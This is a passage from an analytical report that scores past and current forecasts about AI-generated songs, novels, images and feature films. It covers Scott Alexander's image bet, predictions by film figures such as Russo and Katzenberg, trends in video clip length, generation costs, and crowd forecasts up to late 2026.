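Neither scorer found that AI had produced the songs or the bestseller by 2023. AI songs have since come much closer. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Topping that chart is much easier than reaching the Top 40, because it counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, and a few thousand sales can be enough for first place.

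Listeners also struggle to recognise generated music. In a blind test that the streaming service Deezer published the same month, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, and 97% failed to sort them correctly into generated and human-made. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The test also did not cover the survey's task, since a fan who knows every Taylor Swift album is harder to fool than someone hearing an unfamiliar singer.

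The best comparison for prose is a contest that Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon reported in October 2025. AI models and writers with graduate training imitated award-winning authors, and expert readers judged the results without knowing which were which. The readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models worked from a prompt alone. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, expert readers preferred the model. But the excerpts were at most 450 words long, and an 80,000-word novel is nearly 180 times that length. Like tests of single clips, the contest doesn't show whether AI can sustain quality over a full-length work.

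Sales would be a poor test of the bestseller task. An anonymous novel from an AI laboratory could be good enough for the list but miss it for lack of a publisher's marketing, while a famous name on the cover could get a bad book onto it. An author who let AI write most of a book would also have good reasons not to say so.

### The image bet

Alexander's bet about image models is unusually well documented. He was at first more confident than the evidence justified, but later evidence supported his forecast.

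In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object but often combined objects wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The ability to combine the parts of a scene as a description specifies is called compositionality. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix the problem within months. A commenter called Vitor thought it reflected a fundamental limitation of such systems, and that solving it might take something close to general intelligence.

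They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a desert, crossed by a child on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

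On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

The best-of-ten rule made the test easier than it sounds. Suppose a model gets a scene completely right only one time in ten. Its chance of producing at least one correct image in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the five prompts are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the model has a 77% chance of passing three or more, which would have been enough to win the bet. That standard suits a filmmaker who can discard bad takes better than it suits a system that works from a single prompt.

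#### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Google's Imagen had passed three of the five prompts. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. Imagen would not generate people, so he had used robots instead, and he was lenient about a robot farmer that was recognizable as a farmer mainly by its small hat. He added that Imagen had probably been this good before the bet began, since Google had announced it in May.

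Alexander's readers objected. Edwin Chen, founder of Surge AI, a company that supplies human judgements of AI output, had his staff examine the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

Forecasters then predicted whether a model would satisfy Chen in 2023. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, while traders on a prediction market put it at 62%. Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024. DALL-E 3 did better, passing two prompts. Both forecasts were too optimistic, with Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38. Surge AI remained confident that a model would win by 2025.

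#### The deadline

By December 2024 the result depended mostly on who judged the images. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted four successes out of five, using only four images per prompt. Alexander counted three in Imagen 3 results from the same month, because he couldn't see the fox's lipstick.

On 1 June 2025 Alexander used ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander concedes that the judges were right to reject the earlier models, which he thinks got some scenes right by coincidence.

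The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepts in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander won the bet, but denies that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, and a company can patch a known weakness without solving the general problem. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

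Marcus is right that five known prompts are a weak test of a general ability. But his own examples show that failures had become harder to find. In 2022 the models failed on a fox with lipstick, and by 2025 a critic had to ask for a crowd of impossible creatures to make them fail. The harder requests still matter for film, because a script may well call for five people on a stage, each with the right props.

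The bet also shows how much the date a forecast is judged to have come true can depend on the judge. Alexander thought a model had passed in September 2022, but professional reviewers thought none had passed in January 2024. Alexander will also rule on the one-prompt film market. He was more lenient than the reviewers in 2022 but stricter than an outside enthusiast by December 2024, so it is hard to say whether he would judge a film leniently or strictly.

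### Visual effects and a hit song

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* lists two relevant ones. One, from the 2023 edition, was that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects. The other was that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024.

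The effects prediction has come true, though it is hard to say exactly when. Netflix confirmed in July 2025 that its Argentine series *El Eternauta* included a collapsing building made with generative AI. Smaller or undisclosed uses may well have come earlier, and even a single background would count, because the phrase "makes use of" sets no minimum. State of AI now treats capability as a less interesting question than how audiences react.

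The song prediction was much more demanding, and no fully generated song reached the top ten of the Hot 100 in 2024. Both predictions concerned roughly the same technology and period, but a studio could fulfil the other one by using a tool. The song prediction required millions of listeners to choose a particular song over everything else released that month.

### Were the experts too slow and everyone else too fast?

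| Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1968 | No agreed test | Too early on a demanding reading |
| 2016 survey: high-school essay | 2023 (median) | 2023, or very soon after | About right |
| 2016 survey: video from a new angle | 2026 (median) | 2021, but disputed | Too late, if achieved |
| 2016 survey: Top 40 song | 2027 | Not yet due | Unknown |
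| 2016 survey: bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due; later panel says about 2030 | Probably too late |
| Alexander: image bet | June 2025 | Won in June 2025 | Correct |
| Alexander: early claim of victory | September 2022 | Reviewers passed one prompt of five | Too early |
| Metaculus: image bet won in 2023 | End of 2023 | Two prompts of five | Too early |
| State of AI: generative visual effects | 2024 | By July 2025 at the latest | About right |
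| State of AI: top-ten song | 2024 | None on the Hot 100 | Too early |

The table gives some support to the popular view that experts underestimate what AI can do and enthusiasts overestimate how soon the public will embrace it. The forecasts that were probably too cautious came from surveys of researchers about feasibility, and both predictions that depended on listeners or critics were too optimistic about timing.

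But the evidence doesn't support the division between experts and others. Simon and Newell were among the leading experts of their time, and they were too optimistic. The people who expected too much of image models in 2023 were experienced forecasters predicting a technical result that didn't depend on an audience. The type of event seems to matter more than who makes the forecast, but this conclusion rests on only two cultural predictions, one of which has no agreed outcome.

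The surveys offer a fairer test because the researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, so nobody could later leave out the ones the experts got wrong. By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel's forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. According to the Rethink Priorities post, AI moved faster than the panel expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The experts' forecasts were therefore somewhat too late for the abilities that matter most for a script, but not too late in general.

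The 2022 panel looks much worse. Alexander found that AI had done nine tasks earlier than the panel expected and none later. However, he was writing in 2023, and the panel's earliest median date was 2024, so the only errors he could have found were tasks done sooner than forecast. The size of the errors does count against the panel. Respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being done so soon, and AI had already done several of them before the survey began.

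The same problem now affects the creative tasks. The 2016 survey's dates for them run from 2027 to 2049, so in December 2026 the only detectable error is a predicted date that was too late. Tasks that AI completes ahead of schedule can always be counted before tasks that are overdue.

Selective memory adds a further bias. If forecasters had no tendency either way, 20 wrong predictions about technical feats might include ten that were too late and ten that were too early. If writers then retold stories of astonished experts four times as often as stories of slow progress, 80% of the errors readers heard about would look like excessive caution. For predictions about culture, writers might prefer the opposite kind of story, because a promised hit that never arrived makes a better anecdote than a modest success that came early. A four-to-one preference is not extreme, and it would be enough to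 create the whole pattern even if the forecasts were unbiased.

Alexander's bet is less exposed to this because he promised in advance to publish the result whether he won or lost. The surveys are also less exposed, and their forecasts about creative work will soon become more informative, because the 2016 panel's 50% dates for the Top 40 song and the Taylor Swift imitation both fall in 2027. Marcus's prediction about image models also comes due that year.

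## How have dated predictions about AI film fared?

Most dated predictions about AI film are right if the speaker meant a fully generated feature, but wrong if the speaker meant a film comparable to a studio's, made from one prompt. Few speakers said which they meant. Journalists also changed some of the best-known predictions when retelling them, so judging those requires the original wording.

### Joe Russo's two years

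At a festival panel on the future of storytelling in April 2023, someone asked Joe Russo, co-director of *Avengers: Endgame*, how many years it would be before AI could actually create a movie. Porzio (2023) quotes his full answer as "Two years?" Earlier on the panel, Russo had imagined a viewer asking a streaming service for a 90-minute romantic comedy starring the viewer's own avatar and Marilyn Monroe's.

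Coverage of the prediction soon dropped the question mark. The A.V. Club's *Avengers* describes the prediction as a fully AI movie that viewers wouldn't recognize as AI. Russo may therefore have meant any AI film, one that passes for real, or one made on request at home.

Joe Russo's two-year deadline passed in April 2025. If any film counts, he was right within three months, provided one accepts Hooroo Jackson's claim about *Window Seat*, which premiered in July 2023. On the other two readings he was wrong, and as of December 2026 no film satisfies either of them. Landymore's *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, published in April 2026, treated the prediction as a plain failure.

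Russo had a stake in AI, since he said he was on the boards of "a few AI companies". But "Two years?" doesn't sound certain. If he meant there was a 50% chance that the film would exist by then, his Brier score is 0.25 whether or not it did.

### Jeffrey Katzenberg's ten per cent

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, made a more precise prediction in Singapore in November 2023, with a three-year deadline that passed last month. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes him as saying that in the old days "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie", then adding, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now."

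Katzenberg's "10% of that" could mean a tenth of the total labour, or a tenth of the artists working for a tenth of the time. Five hundred artists working for five years make 2,500 artist-years, so the first reading implies 250 artist-years. The second implies 50 artists working for six months, or 25 artist-years, which is 1% of the original labour.

The 2026 features meet the easier target. The makers' own figures imply about 200 person-years for *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, if everyone worked on it throughout, and 31 for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. *Hell Grind* took 0.6 person-years, not counting writing and preparation, and is the only one that might meet the harder target. None of them has been received as world-class, so Katzenberg was right about the labour a film could take but, so far, wrong about its quality.

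Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, describes Katzenberg's prediction as a cut of up to 90% in time and cost, but his quoted words refer to the number of artists and years needed. Needing fewer artists and years may not reduce cost by the same proportion, because computing can replace wages as the main expense, as it did on *Hell Grind*.

Katzenberg repeated the forecast in September 2026. His investment firm, WndrCo, has backed Cartwheel, a startup that develops AI tools for 3D character animation. *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* (Waxman, 2026) adds that Katzenberg plans to start his own studio. That suggests he believes the forecast, but he also gains if other investors believe it.

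### A feature with no actors

The prediction that has held up best came from an unnamed chief executive of a major film company. The investor Josh Wolfe told a conference at Fordham University in January 2024 that he had asked the executive for the craziest thing they could imagine happening in the next two to three years. Fordham's *AI Generated Movies Just Give It Time* reports the answer as "a full cinematic feature starring zero actors", with no cinematography, lighting or set design either.

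That conversation was about three years ago. *Hell Grind* was first shown in May 2026, and *Sanxingdui* reached Chinese cinemas in October, reportedly without actors. The executive got the date roughly right and described the fully generated feature almost exactly. "Zero lighting" was arguably wrong, because Bona had lighting specialists on *Sanxingdui*, although there was nothing physical to light.

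It's less clear that the remark was a forecast. When asked for the craziest thing they can imagine, people don't usually say what they think is likely, and the executive might have put the chance at 10%. Wolfe, who chose to repeat the remark, runs a firm that invests in new technology.

### Elon Musk and Grok

Elon Musk has made two predictions about Grok, his own company's AI, that fall due on 31 December 2026. In October 2025 he predicted that Grok would produce an "at least watchable" film by the end of 2026, with really good ones following in 2027, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's AI-fuelled fever dream gets even hotter* (2025). He gave no minimum length and didn't say how much people could help.

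The second prediction is easier to check. On 22 July 2026, shortly after Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* came out, Musk promised that Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, "will make a full-length movie of The Odyssey that is historically accurate" before the end of the year. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) quotes the post.

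In late October, viewers got a seven-minute video, presented as the first episode of a series. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, reports that it was immediately ridiculed for its jarring scene transitions, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue, though some viewers considered it a good step forward for AI video. The announcement didn't include the number of episodes to follow.

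At a rate of seven minutes in about three months, an 80-minute film would take roughly three years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because nobody outside the project knows when work began, and Higgsfield says it generated *Hell Grind* in two weeks once the preparation was done. A full-length *Odyssey* by New Year's Eve is possible but would be a surprise.

Even if finished, the film would not come from a single prompt, because Grok Imagine makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, reports that the director Dev Walker and a company called Wonder Studios edited the clips together. Musk named only the software in his post, so readers could easily have expected Grok to make the film alone.

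### How long a model can keep going

Researchers tend to make narrower predictions. Tianwei Yin, who co-developed the CausVid model and works at Reve, an AI image-editing startup, discussed the length of generated video with Scientific American in late 2025. *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* paraphrases him as expecting systems to reach five minutes "more efficiently" in 2026, and perhaps an hour not long after by combining existing techniques.

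Yin's forecast was a safe prediction on length alone. CausVid had already reached 14 minutes in 2024, and Cui and colleagues' model reached 12 hours in 2026, though without the memory that a story needs. Sustaining a story for an hour has proved much harder than generating an hour of video. The forecast also matters little for fully generated features, because their makers join short clips and don't need a model that can run for an hour.

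In the same article, Cristóbal Valenzuela, chief executive of the AI video company Runway, said that 60 or 90 minutes with consistent characters and story "still isn't possible" but would be soon. About five months later, Higgsfield showed 95 minutes of *Hell Grind*, in which two critics found the characters' appearance largely consistent. Valenzuela's prediction was accurate if he meant that a team could do this with tools like Runway's. If he meant that a model could do it unaided, the prediction can't be shown wrong, because "soon" has no deadline. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was even less specific. According to the article, he told the BBC only that teenagers still at school might one day use AI to make full-length films.

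### A sceptic's limit

Sceptics rarely give dates, which makes their record hard to check. *Scientific American* says many people think AI video on demand could never run for 20 minutes or an hour, but it names none of them.

In his April 2026 article about Russo, Landymore wrote that AI was "nowhere near good enough to generate entire movies", not even bad ones. *Hell Grind* screened in Cannes the following month. If he meant that AI couldn't supply all the images for a feature, his claim was out of date by May, and arguably had been since 2023. It has held up better as a claim about quality, since JoBlo's critic thought *Hell Grind* didn't match even the weakest films made by people. And if "generate" means that AI does the whole job alone, Landymore is still right.

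### Two questions with written rules

Forecasting sites had fewer questions about AI film with early deadlines, but those questions had rules for what counted. In June 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-generated film or episode would appear on a major streaming service before that September. An otherwise traditional production with a script by ChatGPT wouldn't count, and neither would one with a few AI-generated scenes or backgrounds. Two weeks after opening the question, the Initiative had to clarify that the AI-generated opening credits of Marvel's *Secret Invasion* weren't enough.

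A hundred people made 278 forecasts. Their final forecast of 1% received a near-perfect Brier score, but this slightly overstates their skill, because by the last days there had been no release and there was hardly any time left for one. If a release was equally likely in each of the 11 weeks, a 10% chance in June would have fallen to about 1% by the final week. A 10% forecast at the start would have scored 0.01, which is still very good.

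*Window Seat* premiered while this question was open. If Jackson's claim is right, the first fully generated feature appeared in the same summer that forecasters gave a 1% chance to an AI film of 20 minutes or more appearing on a big service. The two are consistent because the forecasters doubted distribution, but their 1% would have misled anyone who took it as a judgement of what AI could do.

The other question concerned technology alone. Traders in the Manifold market *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book* bet on whether a program would exist in 2025 that could turn the text of a book into a film of an hour or more, without human involvement along the way. Under the market's rules, the film could be noticeably artificial, with odd glitches and imperfectly consistent objects, and the music could come from elsewhere. But most people in a Twitter poll had to find it somewhat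 entertaining for its quality, not for how bad it was.

In August 2025 the market price implied a 20% chance. One trader who had bet on YES linked to a demonstration and wrote that everything its maker had done by hand could be "trivially automated". *Hell Grind* suggests otherwise, because the people making it still discarded more than 98% of the clips for its first 25 minutes.

No program is known to have met the conditions by the end of 2025. The hobbyist who had AI adapt a William Hope Hodgson novel in July 2026 attempted much the same thing, with better models than were available by the deadline, and called the result a failure as cinema. If the answer is no, the August price scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

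### Each prediction scored twice

The table shows whether the event in the column heading had happened by each prediction's deadline, regardless of the prediction's other details. Musk's predictions are the exception because they require Grok. For the two crowds, the table gives the Brier score each crowd's probability would have received on each reading.

| Prediction | Deadline | Fully generated feature | Studio-comparable one-prompt film |
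|---|---|---|---|
| Russo: AI can create a movie | April 2025 | Right | Wrong |
| Katzenberg: a tenth of the labour | November 2026 | Right | Wrong |
| Unnamed executive: no actors or sets | About January 2027 | Right | Wrong so far |
| Yin: five minutes, then an hour | 2026, then "not long after" | Right | Wrong so far |
| Musk: a watchable Grok movie | End of 2026 | Open | Open |
| Musk: Grok's *Odyssey* | End of 2026 | Open; seven minutes by late October | Wrong, since people directed and edited it |
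| Landymore: AI can't generate entire movies | April 2026 | Wrong | Right |
| RAND crowd: 1% | September 2023 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Book-to-film market: 20% | End of 2025 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Leaving Musk aside, the verdict reverses between the third and fourth columns in all seven rows. This is partly because the event in the third column has happened and the one in the fourth hasn't, so every optimist is right about the first and wrong about the second, and every doubter the reverse. Four of the reversals (Russo, Landymore, the RAND crowd and the book market) also assume that *Window Seat* counts.

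The bad scores in the third column are unfair to the two crowds, because their rules excluded that reading. Russo and Landymore set no such rules, so whether either of them was right depends mostly on what "a movie" and "generate" meant, and new evidence about AI can't settle that.

### Interested speakers and forecasters

If the test is a film made from one prompt, people with money or a career in AI film look too optimistic, and the forecasters look good, with an average Brier score of 0.02. But both questions resolved no, so answering 0% to each would have scored even better. Only a question that resolved yes could show whether these forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

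Forecasters have also been too optimistic about a closely related question. In 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 90% chance that an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet that year, and scored 0.81. Adding that question to the two about film raises the average score to 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Because a single question can reverse the result, the record is weak evidence of how accurate these forecasters are.

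The speakers' record is no stronger as evidence. If predictions like those of Russo, Katzenberg and the unnamed executive came true 40% of the time, with success meaning a studio-comparable film made from one prompt, all three would still fail 22% of the time by chance (0.6³). In practice the figure would be higher, because all three predictions depended on the same technology over nearly the same years.

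Forecasters with a financial interest in AI do not always predict early dates. In 2022 the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had already invested in generative AI, published a timeline of what such models might do, warning that "2025 and beyond is just a guess". The accompanying essay, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, lists going "from text to Pixar film" among the things to dream of "multiple decades out". Russo's forecast a year later was for an earlier date. David Holz, who runs the image-generation company Midjourney, was bolder than Sequoia in autumn 2022. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) reports his view that AI might output content in real time, at 30 frames per second, in as little as two years. For video that seems to have been somewhat early, since CausVid, released two months after his date, generated about nine frames per second.

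How these predictions became known probably matters more than who made them. Russo's is well known because he is famous and because "two years" makes a headline. At the same panel, Donald Mustard of Epic Games said he didn't know the timeline but didn't think it was "super far away", and his remark got no anniversary articles. Film people who privately guessed 2035 in 2023 had no reason to announce it and would have got little coverage for doing so. The predictions on record therefore lean towards short deadlines, which are the first that can be missed.

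## What dates do trends, markets and forecasters give now?

The simplest method is to extend the trend in clip length, which reaches 90 minutes between 2030 and 2048, depending on where the trend line starts. These dates are weak forecasts for films, because films consist of short shots. Forecasting crowds have put the first big successes of AI film at around 2030, with wide margins. In April 2026, traders gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to make a film comparable to a studio's from a single prompt by early 2028. The crowd and market forecasts all predate the first showings of the three best-known generated features of 2026.

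### How clip length has grown

In 2016 researchers at MIT and the University of Maryland made some of the first fully AI-generated videos. Each lasted about a second, according to Scientific American. Public models can now make 30 seconds of video in a single pass.

| Date | Public model | Longest clip in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | CogVideo | 4 seconds |
| 2023 | Runway Gen-2 | 4 seconds |
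| December 2024 | OpenAI's Sora | 20 seconds |
| May 2025 | Google's Veo 3 | 8 seconds |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's Sora 2 | 20 seconds |
| July 2026 | ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds |
| August 2026 | Alibaba's Wan3.0 | 30 seconds |
| September 2026 | Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds |
| November 2026 | Sand.ai's MAGI-2 | 30 seconds |

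ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced the 30-second limit for Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. Wan3.0 matched it within four weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026). Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) reports that Google raised its limit too, but only from 10 seconds to 15.

Four companies stopped at 30 seconds, probably not by coincidence. The journalist 王 points out in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次视频生成时长升至30秒* that this is long enough for a standard advertisement or a complete single-take scene in a very short phone serial. Earlier models mostly stopped between 3 and 15 seconds. A company whose customers make advertisements has little reason to pay for the extra computation needed to generate two minutes in one pass. Users can extend an existing clip instead. Kling 4.0's extensions reach two minutes, according to 杨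 in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, but each one is generated separately.

Demonstrations and research systems have gone much further than products.

| Date | Demonstration or research system | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIT and University of Maryland | About 1 second |
| October 2022 | Google's Phenaki | About 2 minutes |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's first Sora videos | Up to 1 minute |
| December 2024 | CausVid | 14 minutes |
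| 2026 | Cui and colleagues' model | 12 hours |

The twelve-hour model in this second table generates video eight times as long as a film, but it keeps only a few seconds of recent video in memory, so it couldn't tell a story. Extrapolating from the table would therefore wrongly suggest that the problem is solved.

### Extending the line to 90 minutes

If the length of product clips doubles at regular intervals, the wait for a given length is

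years needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

Ninety minutes is 5,400 seconds, or 180 times the present 30 seconds, and log₂ 180 is about 7.5. Starting from Sora's 20 seconds, the same target would take 8.1 doublings. Counting from December 2026, the formula gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Starting from 30 seconds | Starting from 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | September 2030 | December 2030 |
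| 12 months | Mid-2034 | Early 2035 |
| 24 months | Late 2041 | Early 2043 |

The projected date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting length, and the record fits several doubling times. Between CogVideo in May 2022 and Seedance 2.5 in July 2026, the longest clip doubled about every 17 months. At that rate it would reach 90 minutes in 2037. Starting from Sora in December 2024 instead gives a doubling time of 34 months and a date of about 2048. ByteDance doubled its own limit from 15 to 30 seconds in less than six months, a pace that would reach 90 minutes in 2030.

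The doubling time also doesn't have to stay constant. In May 2025 a trader in the one-prompt market on Manifold argued that each doubling should be easier than the last, because a model learns most of what it needs about physics in the first second. Another asked how anyone could know that it was getting easier rather than harder. If the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, 7.5 doublings take about four years and end around the start of 2031. If each later one takes 20% longer instead, they take almost 15 years and end in 2041.

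Larger models haven't brought proportionally longer clips either. In early 2025 a trader on Manifold guessed that Sora was about as large as Hunyuan, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and saw no technical barrier to models over 100 times larger. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) gives MAGI-2's size as 480 billion parameters, 37 times Hunyuan's, but MAGI-2's longest clip is only 50% longer than Sora's. The extra size seems to have improved quality instead, as MAGI-2 took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking for video made from a still image.

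### Why a 90-minute clip is the wrong target

The longest shot in the planned film is a more sensible target than 90 minutes, because only the few films deliberately made as single takes need a shot that long. The table applies the formula to three films mentioned earlier and assumes a doubling time of 12 months.

| Target | Length | Doublings from 30 seconds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shot in *Transformers: Revenge of the Fallen* | 36 seconds | 0.3 | Early 2027 |
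| Longest shot in *Whatever Works* | Almost 3 minutes | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |
| The long dialogue in *Hunger* | 16.5 minutes | 5.0 | End of 2031 |
| A whole film in one pass | 90 minutes | 7.5 | Mid-2034 |

For an action film the wait is negligible, because under the same assumptions about shot lengths, only about a dozen of the 1,395 shots in a typical feature would run longer than 30 seconds, and an editor could cut away from those.

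Longer clips do help in another way, because one clip can contain several shots. At 4.3 seconds per shot, a 30-second clip holds about seven, and the model can keep a face consistent across them when it generates them together. A 100-minute film needs 200 such clips, with 199 joins where a character might change. Each doubling of clip length roughly halves the number of joins. Before MAGI-2's release, 智东西's reporters used it to generate a 30-second scene in which an astronaut calls his daughter from a space station. His face and suit stayed the same, and so did a red sticker on the girl's forehead as the framing changed. Keeping that sticker in place across all 200 clips of a film is a different task, and the model's clip length doesn't indicate when that will be possible.

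Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was the most popular model in Arena's ranking on 1 December, although its clips can be only half as long as those of its Chinese competitors.

Total running time is no better as a measure. IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026) reports that Higgsfield raised the maximum length of its platform's videos from one minute to ten in October 2026. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra now plans the work and calls other tools, so the ten minutes come from a production pipeline. The increase amounts to 3.3 doublings in one update, and another 3.2 would reach 90 minutes. But a hobbyist's pipeline had already reached 108 minutes in July, though its maker called the result a failure. Forecasters would like to know how long a generated film can run before viewers can no longer follow it, but nobody has measured that over several years.

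### What a finished minute costs

Prices are easier to compare than abilities. The generation cost of a finished film depends on the price of a clip and on how much footage the makers throw away:

cost per finished minute = 60 × price per second × shooting ratio

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 a second at 720p, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). MAGI-2 has a list price of 0.5 yuan a second at the sharper 1080p, which 智东西 says is about a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5. The table converts yuan to dollars at $0.15 per yuan and uses shooting ratios of 8, which the hobbyist's film needed, and 63, the estimate for *Hell Grind*.

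| Model | Price per second | Finished minute, ratio 8 | Finished minute, ratio 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $0.07 | $34 | $265 |
| MAGI-2, 1080p | $0.075 | $36 | $284 |
| Wan3.0, 1080p | $0.18 | $86 | $680 |
| Seedance 2.5, 1080p | About $0.75 | About $360 | About $2,840 |

*Hell Grind*'s stated computing budget was $400,000, or about $4,200 per finished minute. Generating enough footage for a 90-minute film, while discarding the same share of the footage, would now cost about $255,000 with Seedance 2.5 and $26,000 with MAGI-2. Both are small sums for a studio, so further price falls will have little effect on when professional-quality films arrive.

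Google's price fell from $0.10 to $0.07 per second of footage between July and November 2026. At that rate it would halve every seven months, but two prices from one company are weak evidence of a trend. The formula also leaves out the software that plans and checks the shots, which may cost as much as the footage in a one-prompt film. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, the hobbyist's 51,461 seconds of footage came to $5,146 at July's price. The hobbyist estimates having used about another $5,000 of language-model output, although a flat subscription of $200 a month covered it.

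In early 2025, a trader on Manifold argued that a video model doesn't have to be reliable to make a film if one clip in 50 is good enough and another AI can recognise it. Cheap footage matters most to this argument, because a filmmaker would have to generate 50 clips for each one used. At Google's current price, the footage would cost $210 per finished minute, or under $19,000 for 90 minutes. A sceptic replied that a model able to produce film-quality shots at all would probably produce them more than 2% of the time.

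The hobbyist found that after a shot failed once, a retry was much more likely than usual to fail too. So some shots are hard for the model however many times it tries, which an average success rate doesn't show. If the model could not produce 5% of the shots in a typical feature, about 70 shots would still be missing no matter how much the filmmaker spent.

### What the crowds expect

These are the latest values for the main open questions, with the number of people behind each.

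| Event | Forecast | Forecasters or traders | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature tops a streaming chart | Median June 2029 | 173 | 30 October 2025 |
| Critically acclaimed AI feature | Median January 2031 | 106 | 2 November 2025 |
| AI film earns $100 million in cinemas | February 2037 | 4 | February 2026 |
| One-prompt film, studio-comparable, by early 2028 | 26% | 4,400 | 18 April 2026 |
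| One-prompt film as good as *The Room*, in 2028 | 68% | 205 | September 2024 |
| One-prompt Star Trek and Star Wars crossover, public and cheap, in 2030 | 47% | 16 | December 2025 |

The streaming forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022). Its lower and upper quartiles were January 2027 and July 2038, more than eleven years apart, and 5.4% of the probability lay beyond 2199. Presumably the forecasters who favored those very late dates doubt that audiences will ever put such a film at number one, rather than expect AI to take two centuries to make it.

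The crowd put the first 25% of its probability on a period that is now almost over, and no AI feature is known to have topped a major service. Removing the dates that have passed and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged would move the median from 2029 to about 2032. A sensible forecaster would also consider the release of AI features in 2026, which suggests an earlier date, and *Sanxingdui*'s ticket sales, which suggest a later one.

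The crowd didn't revise this forecast much in 2025. Between late August and late October, the median moved by one day and the number of forecasters stayed at 173, although the upper quartile moved later by eleven months. The median may be stable because opinion has settled or because forecasters haven't updated their old forecasts.

The forecast for critical acclaim did move later. In March 2025, Metaculus showed a median of July 2030. By November, a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024) showed January 2031. The median had moved six months later in eight months, much as AI researchers' dates for hit songs moved later between surveys. The lower quartile moved seven months later, to February 2028, and the upper quartile only one month.

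The last three rows of the table are useful mainly for comparison. In early 2025 the one-prompt market traded at 37% to 40%. A few months earlier, the version with the lower standard stood at 68% on Manifold. Dividing the first price by the second (38 ÷ 68) gives about a 56% chance that, if AI can make a watchable bad film from a prompt in 2028, it can also make a good one. That seems high, given how much films by human crews vary in quality.

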